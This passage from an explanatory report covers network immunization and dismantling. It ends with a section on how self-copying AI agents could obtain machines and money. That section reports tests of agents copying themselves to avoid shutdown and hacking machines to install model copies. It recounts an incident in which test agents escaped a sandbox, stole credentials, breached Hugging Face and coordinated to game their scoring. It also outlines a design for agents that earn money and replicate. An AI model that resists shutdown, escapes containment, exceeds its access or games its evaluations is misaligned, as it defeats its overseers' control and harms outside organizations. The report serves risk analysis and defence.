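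The formula describes the node at the end of a random edge, whereas acquaintance immunization starts from a random node. Lee and Jo (2026) explain in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* that the average degrees found in these two ways can differ if the wiring isn't random. The expected degree of a random neighbour of a random node is never lower than E[k]. It equals E[k] if the network consists of separate groups and all nodes within a group have the same degree. If hubs connect mostly to nodes with few edges, starting from a random node finds hubs more often than the formula implies.

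The example network has 10 hubs among its 1,000 nodes. A random pick is a hub 1% of the time, and a random neighbour is a hub 34% of the time. The first few hubs turn up quickly, but later draws increasingly land on hubs that are already immune. Reaching all 10 takes about 87 draws on average, 30 of them to find the last hub. By then the defender has also immunized about 56 ordinary nodes, for a total of about 66, compared with 10 for a defender with a full map.

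Cohen and colleagues also describe a stricter variant that immunizes a node only after it has been drawn twice. Hubs are drawn twice much more often than ordinary nodes. In the example, drawing every hub twice takes about 138 draws, but only about 14 nodes are immunized. This variant suits a defender for whom asking is much easier than immunizing.

### How many nodes the method must immunize

Let p be the number of draws divided by the number of nodes. A node of degree k comes up p times on average and points to each of its neighbours equally often, so it never points to a particular neighbour with probability e^(−p/k). Let ν be the average of this probability over the nodes at the ends of random edges. A node with k neighbours then escapes immunization with probability ν^k, which is very small for a hub. Cohen and colleagues show that the giant component disappears when

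Σ [k(k − 1)P(k)/E[k]] ν^(k−2) e^(−2p/k) = 1

With p = 0, the left side is E[k²]/E[k] − 1, the average number of edges leading onward. The extra factors give the chance that a path through a node of degree k stays open, which requires that none of the k − 2 neighbours off the path pointed to the node and that the node pointed to neither of its two neighbours on the path. For an infection that crosses each edge with probability T, the right side becomes 1/T.

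According to the equation, a large network with the same proportions as the example needs 13 draws for every 100 nodes. Those draws immunize 9.4% of the nodes, whereas random immunization would have to cover 97%.

For power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that immunizing about 25% of nodes is enough, whereas random immunization would have to cover nearly all of them. Simulations with a million nodes agreed with the theory, and the twice-drawn variant needed even fewer immunizations. They put the share of nodes that must be asked to name a neighbour higher, at 81% for an exponent of 2.5, 52% for 3 and 28% for 3.5, or roughly 40%, 30% and 20% if each node names more than one. The 81% is hard to reconcile with the 25%, because by their own formulas that many draws would immunize more than a third of the nodes in a network with a minimum degree of 1. The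 two figures may describe different networks.

The calculation is simple only if immunization is perfect. *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks* (2016) explains that a vaccinated person must have at least one neighbour who named them, and that neighbour is more likely to have few contacts. If vaccinated people can still pass on the infection, their contacts are no longer a random sample and the usual branching argument no longer holds. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) finds that acquaintance immunization also has a lower threshold than random choice for SIS infections, at both high and low degree exponents.

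A defender who can move through the network may not need a random sample. A random walk repeatedly steps from a node to one of its neighbours, and it visits nodes in proportion to their degree. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that immunizing every node on such a walk works as well as acquaintance immunization.

### Asking for a better-connected neighbour

Most people can tell which of their friends know more people than they do. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) uses this to improve the method by asking a randomly chosen node for a neighbour with more connections than it has, and moving on to another node if there is none. In the example network, an ordinary node can then name only a hub. About 53 questions would find all 10 hubs, without immunizing any ordinary nodes.

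In a second version, people name a random neighbour who has more connections than some small cutoff. Gallos and colleagues tested both versions on three networks from an online community with about 10,000 members, where links recorded contacts such as messages and guestbook entries. Ordinary acquaintance immunization had to cover about 26% of members to break up the giant component. With a cutoff of 7 connections, the figure fell to about 6%, close to the result for full targeting, and with a cutoff of 4 it was still below 10%. Asking for a better-connected friend gave a result between 6% and 26%. If the cutoff is too high, too few members exceed it to break up the network.

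Gallos and colleagues found that always asking for the best-connected neighbour can fail completely, because almost everyone names the same few hubs and the defender never learns of the others. Starting from hubs doesn't help much either. In networks where hubs connect mainly to nodes with few edges, a hub's random neighbour is usually a poor choice to immunize.

Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, studied a method in which a defender looks at n random nodes, immunizes the one with the highest degree, and repeats this with a new group. Unlike acquaintance immunization, it doesn't use neighbours. With n = 1 this is random immunization, and with n equal to the whole network it is full targeting. On classical random graphs, groups of about 10 did nearly as well as a complete map. On power-law networks with exponents between 2 and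 3, the group size has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. Otherwise, the share of nodes the defender must immunize approaches 100% as the network grows.

Small groups work less well when hubs are rare. In the example network, a group of 10 contains a hub only about a tenth of the time, and the defender must immunize someone from every group. Finding all the hubs this way would take about 250 immunizations, compared with 66 for random neighbours.

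### Tests on contact data

Lee and Jo review several tests that used data on real contacts. In 2009 Christakis and Fowler followed a flu outbreak among 744 Harvard students, some chosen at random and others whom those students had named as friends. The outbreak among the friends ran about 14 days ahead of the one in the random group, as expected if the friends had more contacts.

Tests of immunization itself have relied on simulation. Manzo and van de Rijt used the numbers of contacts that 2,029 people reported in a French survey, and immunized 10 people a day. Without immunization, 437 people were infected at the peak. Immunizing random people reduced the peak to 174, immunizing random neighbours reduced it to 62, and immunizing the people with the most contacts reduced it to 16. In simulations on the contact networks of 75 Indian villages, Yang and co-workers found a much smaller benefit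 from choosing neighbours. Random vaccination cut total infections by 32.3%, and vaccinating people whom random villagers named cut them by a further 10.7%. Vaccinating the best-connected villagers left about a third as many infections as random vaccination.

Acquaintance immunization therefore achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over random choice in the French case, but at most a quarter of it in the villages. One likely reason is that the village maps include the clusters that the theory leaves out, while the French results come from a version of the network with hardly any clustering. Manzo and van de Rijt had to generate the connections in that network because the French survey didn't record how people's contacts knew each other.

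Once an outbreak has begun, tracing infections backwards can find hubs more efficiently. Because hubs both catch and pass on more infections, the person who infected a known case has degree k with probability roughly proportional to k²P(k), rather than kP(k). Kojaku and co-workers simulated backward tracing on a real contact network of 567 people, where it cut the peak by about 50%, compared with 15% in their control group. A similar approach for AI agents would be to check which suppliers a sample of detected agents had used.

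Contacts also change over time. *Immunization strategies for epidemic processes in time-varying contact networks* (2013) found that methods based on random choice did worse than ranking nodes by the contacts observed so far. Even a short observation period was enough to rank the nodes with the most contacts near the top.

*Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models people who meet both in pairs and in groups of three, where two infected members together can infect the third. Each person in a random sample names one contact to immunize. When few people are infected, it works better to choose the contact by how often the two met as a pair. When infection is widespread, it works better to choose by how often they met in groups, because a group is then more likely to contain two infected people. Switching between these rules worked much better than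 random immunization, but not as well as full targeting. In this model, the share of people who had to be immunized rose with the number already infected, so a delayed response required immunizing more people.

### When part of the network is missing

Acquaintance immunization needs less data than targeting by degree, but it still needs a list from which to draw the first nodes and a way to identify those nodes' neighbours. Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, tested what happens when this information is incomplete. They generated networks of 1,000 nodes that resembled a network of people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, hid a random share of the nodes from the defender, and simulated SIR outbreaks on the full networks.

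Targeting by known degree became much less effective when data were missing. When the defender could immunize 15% of the nodes, the average outbreak infected 11% of the population if the data were complete and 42% if four-fifths of the nodes were hidden, compared with 58% without any immunization. Random immunization was the worst method at every level of missing data.

Acquaintance immunization overtook targeting once 40% to 80% of nodes were missing, depending on how many the defender could immunize. Lee and Jo summarize this as more than half. But this crossover occurred only in versions where the defender had some complete information. In one, the defender had a full list of nodes. In another, the list was incomplete, but the people on it could name all their contacts, including hidden ones, and the defender could find and immunize those contacts. When both the list and the contacts were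 incomplete, which Rosenblatt and colleagues consider the most realistic case, acquaintance immunization did not overtake targeting.

The most useful version kept adding newly named contacts to the list. On the Colorado Springs networks, it usually did at least as well as acquaintance immunization with a complete list, and on those with moderate clustering it improved slightly as more nodes were hidden. The people added this way tended to be well connected, so later draws came from a better sample. A defender who already asks people about their contacts can get this benefit with little extra work.

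### Where the method fails

If all nodes have the same degree, a random neighbour is no better than a random node, and the threshold equation gives the same result for acquaintance immunization as for random immunization. The gains are small when degrees differ only modestly. Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated their test on networks with few or no hubs, modeled on school friendships. With 40% of nodes hidden and 10% immunized, targeting by degree reduced the outbreak by 5 percentage points more than random immunization did, compared with 13 points on the Colorado Springs networks.

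*An Immunization Strategy for Hidden Populations* calls acquaintance immunization impractical for hidden populations because it starts with a random sample, which nobody can draw from them. If investigators can reach only one part of the network, they will mostly hear about hubs in that part.

People can also give false answers. Cohen and colleagues expected less manipulation than in a scheme that asks people how many contacts they have, because people can't get a vaccine by exaggerating their own popularity. They also suggested occasionally immunizing a random person instead of the one named, which would make the outcome harder to manipulate.

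The method still works if some answers are random, but it needs more draws and immunizations. If half the answers in the example network pointed to a random node, finding all the hubs would take about 170 draws and 140 immunizations. Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem, because if everyone refuses to name a particular hub, no number of draws will find it, and one missed hub can be enough to keep a sizeable component connected. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the method might help break up terrorist networks, but members of those networks have good reason to protect their most important contacts.

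## When the most connected node is the wrong target

The case for immunizing the most connected nodes depends on four assumptions: the wiring is random, every node is equally hard to immunize, protection is complete, and the remaining nodes keep the connections they had. If any of these is false, another node may be a better target, or the infection may keep spreading after the defender has protected every hub.

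### Bridges with few edges

A node's degree is the number of edges it has, regardless of where they lead. Suppose a gateway with two edges is the only link between two clusters of 50 computers. Immunizing the gateway confines an outbreak to the cluster where it began, but immunizing a computer with 40 edges inside one cluster may not cut any other computers off from each other, because its neighbours can still reach each other directly.

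Betweenness measures how much a node serves as a bridge. For every pair of other nodes, one finds the shortest paths between them and takes the share that pass through the node. Its betweenness is the sum of these shares:

C_B(v) = Σ σ_ww′(v) / σ_ww′

Here σ_ww′ is the number of shortest paths between nodes w and w′, and σ_ww′(v) is the number that pass through v. The gateway has only two edges, but it lies on every path between the clusters, so its betweenness is 50 × 50 = 2,500, out of 4,950 pairs.

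In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues removed nodes from six networks in order of degree or betweenness, ranking them either once at the start or again after every removal. Ranking again nearly always did more damage, because each removal changes which nodes the remaining paths pass through.

Neither degree nor betweenness was always the better measure. They worked about equally well on an Internet map of 2,210 separately run networks. Betweenness worked better on a network of 2,010 physicists linked by joint papers, and degree worked better on a classical random graph. Degree did worst on a Watts–Strogatz network, where a few shortcuts connect distant parts of a ring. Removing about a quarter of that network's nodes by updated degree did less damage than removing the same share by any of the other three methods.

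Holme and colleagues also found that clustering makes degree a poorer guide to which nodes to target. If a hub's neighbours are connected to each other, a neighbour with few edges can lie on many of the same paths as the hub.

### Choosing nodes as a set

Computing betweenness requires a complete map, and the time it takes grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a faster score called collective influence, which uses only a node's surroundings:

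CI_ℓ(i) = (k_i − 1) Σ (k_j − 1)

The sum covers all nodes j exactly ℓ steps from node i. With ℓ = 1, a node of degree 3 whose neighbours each have 100 edges scores 2 × 297 = 594. A node of degree 20 whose neighbours each have 2 edges scores 380, and a hub whose neighbours have no other edges scores zero. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, lowers its neighbours' degrees by one, recalculates the scores and repeats until the giant component is gone. Setting ℓ = 3 works practically as well as using a larger value.

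Morone and Makse tested collective influence on a network of 469,013 Twitter users. When it had destroyed the giant component, removing the same number of users by degree still left 37% of the network connected. They attribute degree's poor performance partly to hubs that cluster together, as on the router map of the Internet. They also used phone records from 14 million people in Mexico, linking two people if they had called each other at least three times in three months. Breaking up this network by collective influence took about 500,000 (35%) fewer removals than with a continually updated degree ranking.

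They also claimed that nodes with few edges but well-connected surroundings are among the most important in a network. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, disputed this and found smaller sets of nodes to remove. Their algorithm, Min-Sum, starts by breaking every loop in the network, because a network without loops is easy to take apart. It repeatedly passes estimates between neighbouring nodes of how many removals each possible choice would require, then uses them to pick a small set of nodes whose removal breaks all the loops.

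The remaining network is a collection of trees. The algorithm repeatedly takes the largest tree and splits it by removing the node that leaves the smallest pieces, none larger than half the tree. Finally, it puts back removed nodes wherever this doesn't make a component too large. This step matters most in real networks, where many removals break only short loops that did little to hold the network together.

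Min-Sum broke up a random graph with a mean degree of 3.5 by removing 17.8% of its nodes, compared with 20.6% for collective influence. Theory puts the minimum at about 17.5%, so Morone and Makse's estimate of 19.3% was too high. Ranking nodes once by degree and removing them in that order, without updating the ranking, would require removing about 31%, according to the exact percolation condition.

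On a Twitter network, Braunstein and colleagues report removing 3.4% of nodes, compared with 5.6% for collective influence. Most of that difference comes from putting back nodes that didn't need to be removed. Adding this step to collective influence cuts its figure by about a third, to roughly 3.8%. On a YouTube network of 1.13 million nodes, the two methods remove almost the same share, 3.97% and 4.03%, when both include the step. A defender can therefore get most of the benefit by starting with a simpler ranking and then putting back the unnecessary removals.

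Braunstein and colleagues also ran their algorithm 1,000 times on one random graph, breaking ties differently each time. The sets of nodes it chose were almost equal in size, but any two shared only 82% of their nodes on average. Breaking up the network by removing the nodes that appeared most often across all the sets required removing 20.1% of the network instead of 17.8%, because some of those nodes were redundant. The value of immunizing a node depends on which others the defender immunizes, so no fixed list of the most important nodes can be optimal.

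In a further test on a random graph with a mean degree of 6, the researchers barred the algorithm from removing any node with fewer than five edges. The set of nodes it had to remove grew by only about 50, or 0.2%. Low-degree nodes can be crucial bridges between clusters, but in a randomly joined network a defender can target other nodes instead and remove barely any more in total.

### When hubs cost more to remove

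These comparisons count every removal equally, but removing a hub may do more harm. Closing a large cloud provider, for example, would hurt more ordinary customers than closing a small one. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2018) lets each node's removal carry a different weight. In its tests, the weight is the number of edges a node has when it is removed, so the total is the share of all edges destroyed.

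On an online social network, Min-Sum reduced the giant component to 80% of its original size by removing 5% of the nodes. Many of those nodes were hubs, so removing them destroyed 40% of the edges. For the same number of edges destroyed, random removal reduced the giant component to about 75%, and Ren and colleagues' method reduced it to 62%.

In this network, the method avoided hubs. It looks for a low-cost way to cut the network in two. It weights each edge based on the cost of removing the nodes at its ends, and uses an eigenvector of the resulting matrix to divide the nodes into two groups with a low total edge weight between them. It then removes a low-cost set of nodes that touches every edge between the groups, and repeats the process within each group.

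*Human Trafficking in Mexico* (2022) applied the same method to a trafficking network. The first person it selected would take about as many resources to remove as someone with an average number of connections, but was crucial for communication between the others.

The strong result for random removal comes largely from how Ren and colleagues measured damage. Removing random nodes until 40% of the edges are gone takes out about 23% of all nodes, so the giant component would shrink to about 77% of its original size even if all the remaining nodes stayed connected.

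In a randomly joined network, hubs remain good targets even when the cost of removing a node is proportional to its degree. A node of degree k contributes k(k − 1) to the percolation condition and costs k to remove, so its contribution per unit of cost is k − 1. In the example network, money spent on a hub of degree 100 achieves 99 times as much as money spent on a node of degree 2. If cost rose with the square of degree, the advantage would shrink to a factor of about two. Avoiding hubs therefore makes sense when the network has cheap bridges between clusters, or when cost rises much faster than degree.

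Breaking up a network looks much harder when removals are counted in edges instead of nodes. For a random graph with a mean degree of 3.5, the best method in *Network higher-order structure dismantling* (2024) removed 48% of the edges and the next best 60%, although Min-Sum can break up such a graph by removing under 18% of its nodes. For a power-law network with a mean degree of 6, the two methods removed 68% and 78% of the edges. *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling* (2019) describes another approach, which trains a program by reinforcement learning to choose the removals.

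### Protection that leaks

So far, an immunized node could never catch the infection. Protection is leaky if some exposures still get through, as they probably would at a cloud provider that checks its customers' identities. Let s_k be the share of exposures that still infect a node of degree k. The mean-field equation becomes

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λ s_k k (1 − ρ_k) Θ

and the same steps as before give the threshold

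λ_c = E[k] / E[k² s_k]

In the example network, suppose that each hub still catches 10% of exposures and ordinary nodes have no protection. Then

E[k² s_k] = (990 × 4 + 10 × 10,000 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 13.96

λ_c = 2.98 / 13.96 = 0.21

Without protection the threshold is 0.029, so leaky protection raises it about sevenfold. Leaky protection would still fail to stop an infection with λ = 0.3, which complete protection of the hubs would stop. To stop that infection, the hubs would have to block about 94% of exposures. In this formula, letting 10% of exposures through at every hub has the same effect as protecting nine of every ten hubs completely and leaving the tenth exposed.

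With no leak, the formula gives 0.75, whereas deleting the hubs and their edges gave 0.60. The figures differ because the formula keeps the edges to protected hubs and assumes that every edge of an infected node is equally likely to lead to one of these hubs. But the edge through which a node caught the infection must lead to an unprotected node, and the infection can pass back along it. The 0.60 figure takes this into account.

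Hubs are particularly vulnerable to leaks in protection because they face so many exposures. With λ = 0.3 and protection that lets through 10% of exposures, a hub with 50 infected neighbours catches the infection at 1.5 times the rate at which it recovers, so it is infected about 60% of the time. If every node lets through at least a share s of exposures, protection can raise the epidemic threshold by at most a factor of 1/s. In a power-law network with an exponent of 3 or below, the threshold still tends to zero as the network grows.

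Detecting and shutting down infected hubs quickly could add a second barrier. If this cut the infections that hubs pass on to 10% of what they would otherwise be, the two leaks would multiply to 1% and the threshold would rise considerably, to 0.60.

### Infections that persist around one hub

A star, which is a hub with k neighbours that have no other edges, shows how a single hub can keep an SIS infection alive. At low spreading rates, an infected hub infects about λk neighbours before it recovers, and each of them reinfects the hub with a probability of about λ. The infection can sustain itself if λ²k is above 1, or

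λ > 1/√k

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras derive the same condition from the equations for the hub and its neighbours. In the simulations in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (2012), the threshold is about 1.5 times the value this condition gives. For a hub with 100 edges, the simulated threshold is 0.15, while the mean-field formula gives 0.02.

The mean-field formula makes the infection look more persistent than it is on a star. On large power-law networks with exponents above 3, it makes the infection look less persistent than it is, because 1/√k for the largest hub keeps falling as the network grows. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conclude that the largest hub determines the threshold for any exponent above 2.5, and that the mean-field formula is right only for exponents between 2 and 2.5.

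Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that the SIS threshold tends to zero for every exponent above 3, provided each node has at least three edges. In their proof, each of the largest hubs can sustain an infection among its neighbours for a time that grows exponentially with λ²k. If the infection dies out around one hub, it can return from another because the paths between them are short. With enough large hubs, reinfection happens faster than the infection dies out, so it persists around most of them for an extremely long time.

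This persistence may involve few nodes. For exponents just above 3, Chatterjee and Durrett show that the infected share lies roughly between λ² and λ³ when λ is small. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) found that an infection can reach a hub and all its neighbours without spreading further. Small hubs cannot sustain an infection for long. Chatterjee and Durrett's explicit survival bound for a star with k edges applies only when λ²k is at least 50, which at λ = 0.1 means a hub with at least 5,000 edges.

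In the example network, immunizing nine hubs raised the mean-field threshold to 0.20. The tenth hub, which was not immunized, keeps about 70 of its edges. A star of that size has a threshold of about 0.18 by the simulation rule, or 0.12 by the simple formula. The mean-field figure therefore somewhat overstates how safe the network is when the defender misses one hub.

The problem does not arise in the ordinary SIR model, because a hub can be infected only once. In Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's SIR simulations with an exponent of 4.5, the threshold stayed near the mean-field value of 0.31, while the rule based on the largest hub predicted 0.06 to 0.11. The problem can return if each node represents a group, because the infection can then pass between the group's members. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) analyses an SIR model in which nodes are towns or social circles. With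 one very large hub added, the threshold falls with the square root of the hub's degree.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras caution that their SIS result matters less for real diseases, because people's contacts change quickly, which is closer to the constant reshuffling the mean-field formula assumes.

### The assumption of fixed wiring

All these immunization calculations assume that no new edges form while the defender removes or protects nodes, so a node that loses a neighbour doesn't replace it. Ranking the nodes again after each removal accounts for the lost edges but still doesn't allow new ones.

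The results depend heavily on the assumption that the network does not replace edges to immunized hubs. In the example network, immunizing all ten hubs raises the threshold to 0.60 because the infection can no longer spread through the edges that led to them. If those edges moved to ten of the remaining nodes, the mean-field threshold would be only about 0.05. Holme and colleagues doubted that their results would apply well to social networks, partly because an organization under attack would probably change its connections to protect itself. If one supplier turned away an AI agent, the agent could likewise try another.

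## How a self-copying AI agent could obtain machines and money

To make another working copy of itself, an AI agent needs an internet-connected machine, a model, and software that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands. The agent can copy its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and run them on the new machine, which then needs one or more GPUs. Alternatively, the copy can send its requests to a company that runs the model and charges for use. The new machine can then be a cheap server without a GPU, but the copy stops working if the company closes its account. In both cases the agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access key, and if it rents the machine it also needs money.

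*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists the hardware requirements of two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, high-end data-center GPUs, and about 119 GB of disk space for its weights. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, an older GPU, and may fit on a top consumer graphics card.

An agent could get all this in three ways:

- By breaking into machines. It buys nothing, so the only firms involved are the machine's owner, the company that hosts it and perhaps a website that offers the weights for download.
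- By using stolen accounts. The suppliers are the cloud providers, model companies and hosting platforms where the accounts are held, and the real customers get the bill.
- By buying service. The agent then needs a cloud provider or GPU rental market, possibly a model company, and some way to pay, such as a card or cryptocurrency.

### Controlled tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, 
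measured the necessary skills separately in RepliBench (2025), a set of tests that covered obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarizes the results: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from the company Anthropic, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt is enough for that. An agent would also have to complete all the steps in sequence, so its chance of producing a working copy could be much lower. In December 2025, AISI reported that success in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% since 2023, and that it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

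Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested whether agents would copy themselves to avoid being shut down. They put each of 21 model variants, released between 2024 and mid-2025, in charge of a service on a group of machines and told it to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. It also removed any copies the agent added to that service, so the agent had to start a separate service that the process would not shut down.

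Fourteen of the variants launched extra copies in more than half of their runs, but only seven set up a separate service in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, in 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped the shutdowns in only 20%. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so each variant probably had only about ten runs. The agents already had permission to use the machines, and their instructions gave them a reason to make copies, so the results are better evidence of the models' abilities than of their inclinations.

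*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes experiments in which an agent also had to break into another machine. With a single prompt and no further help, the agent had to find a security flaw in a web application on that machine, use the flaw to obtain login details, copy a model and its software there, and start them. The researchers counted a copy as working if it answered requests.

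| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

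The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights are private. The higher percentages, which exclude refusals, are more relevant to deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent could retrain an open model to stop refusing.

Copying was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target machine in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B was given direct access to the target and copied itself 70% of the time.

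A copy could also attack the next machine. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first prompt. The researchers had rented these machines from three firms and prepared them as targets.

Real targets would be much harder to find and break into. Each test application had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where the agent could reach them. The researchers also told the agent where its target was. They think the main obstacle outside the lab would be finding machines that have a suitable GPU, are reachable over the internet and are easy enough to break into. Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs. Many of those that do probably belong to cloud providers and GPU rental firms, so even an agent that pays for nothing may depend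 on the same suppliers' machines.

In most successful runs, the agent copied the model's weights directly from the attacking machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets online. Blocking those downloads would not have stopped the other runs.

An agent that found targets might have plenty of time to attack them. Making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time for a company to detect an intrusion was 10 days, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Copying leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual GPU use, but these are also common in ordinary AI work.

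### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never planned to release, could attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. On the internet, they found login credentials that belonged to users of Hugging Face and other services. They used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

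METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to over a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

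The agents got storage and computing from several suppliers without paying for either. For four days they kept tools and stolen credentials in someone else's account at a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing firm, and used it as a base for the attack. The application could be reached without logging in, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

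In an unrelated training run in May, OpenAI agents had used exposed credentials to set up a small program that relayed web traffic on Hugging Face's hosting service. Running a relay takes far less computing than running a model, but the incident shows how an agent could get a program running through a stolen account. Even if a supplier secures its own systems well, its customers may leave their accounts or applications open.

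OpenAI's experiments had launched the agents, and their models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so this was not a self-sustaining population on rented machines. Activity declined after many of the runs ended on July 12. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on July 20 and stopped all use of the research model on July 25. But some of the access the agents had gained outlasted them. On July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server.

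Some experts blame poor containment. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of the test environment "extremely lax". He says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, calls the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

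OpenAI's own account largely supports the charge of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on duty let the test continue. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package server. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

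But the agents also got past defenses that OpenAI did not run, including Hugging Face's, and METR found that they joined the attack though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Better containment would have prevented this incident, but it would not stop an agent that someone released on purpose.

AISI had a similar problem in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations. They tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source software project.

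### Paying for copies

An agent that paid for its own computing would not need stolen machines or its developer's computers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, warns in Hürriyet Daily News that the original developer could not switch off an agent running on hardware that someone else provides. The agent could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money to pay for them.

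Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent might obtain machines and money through three connected loops of earning, copying and adapting. In the earning loop, the agent does paid work online, receives the money in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and spends it on model access, computing and storage. It can support itself if its expected income covers these costs, plus transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts.

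The copying loop begins when the agent has saved enough for another machine. It rents one, transfers its code, memory and keys, and starts a copy, which earns money and makes copies in the same way. The group survives shutdowns if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. An agent that completes only the earning loop is much easier to stop, however much money it has, because closing the one host or account it depends on can disable it.

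In the adaptation loop, the agent tracks its profits, failures and account bans, tests changes to its own methods and code, and reverses any that make things worse. This is meant to keep it running when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends.

Parts of the earning loop already exist. Some services accept cryptocurrency for model access and computing. An agent called Truth Terminal manages a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about another agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

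An agent earning $200 a week could barely pay for one copy of itself. Renting an A100 around the clock to run the smaller Qwen model costs about $170 to $340 a week, at $1–2 an hour. At the lowest price, the agent would have about $30 left each week and would need more than five weeks to save a week's rent for a second copy, even with no other expenses. The larger model, at $5–8 an hour, would cost at least $840 a week.

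In the tests that Qu and colleagues cite, agents also still failed at most ordinary paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. Newer agents probably do better, and an agent needs only one kind of work that reliably pays more than it costs. Qu and colleagues know of no benchmark that measures both income and costs. They add that agents tend to accumulate errors over long tasks, and that an agent that changes its own methods may get worse at things it could already do.

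The copying loop is mostly a proposal. Software can already rent cloud machines and install programs, and the self-replication experiments show agents can install a working model. A project called Spore.fun also lets agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. But most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value comes mainly from online popularity. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

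Who controls the money affects how easy it would be to stop the copies. If they all share a wallet with their developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect early systems to be set up like this because it lets the developer profit. If every copy has its own wallet, there is no shared fund to withdraw, and stopping the copies depends on the firms that sell them services.

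A shortage of computing power could also limit how far the copies spread. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says agents would need human help to greatly increase their computing power, because advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. This is a strong argument against a rapid takeover of the internet, but a weaker one against a small population of copies, since a model that runs on a single A100 GPU has already copied itself in tests.

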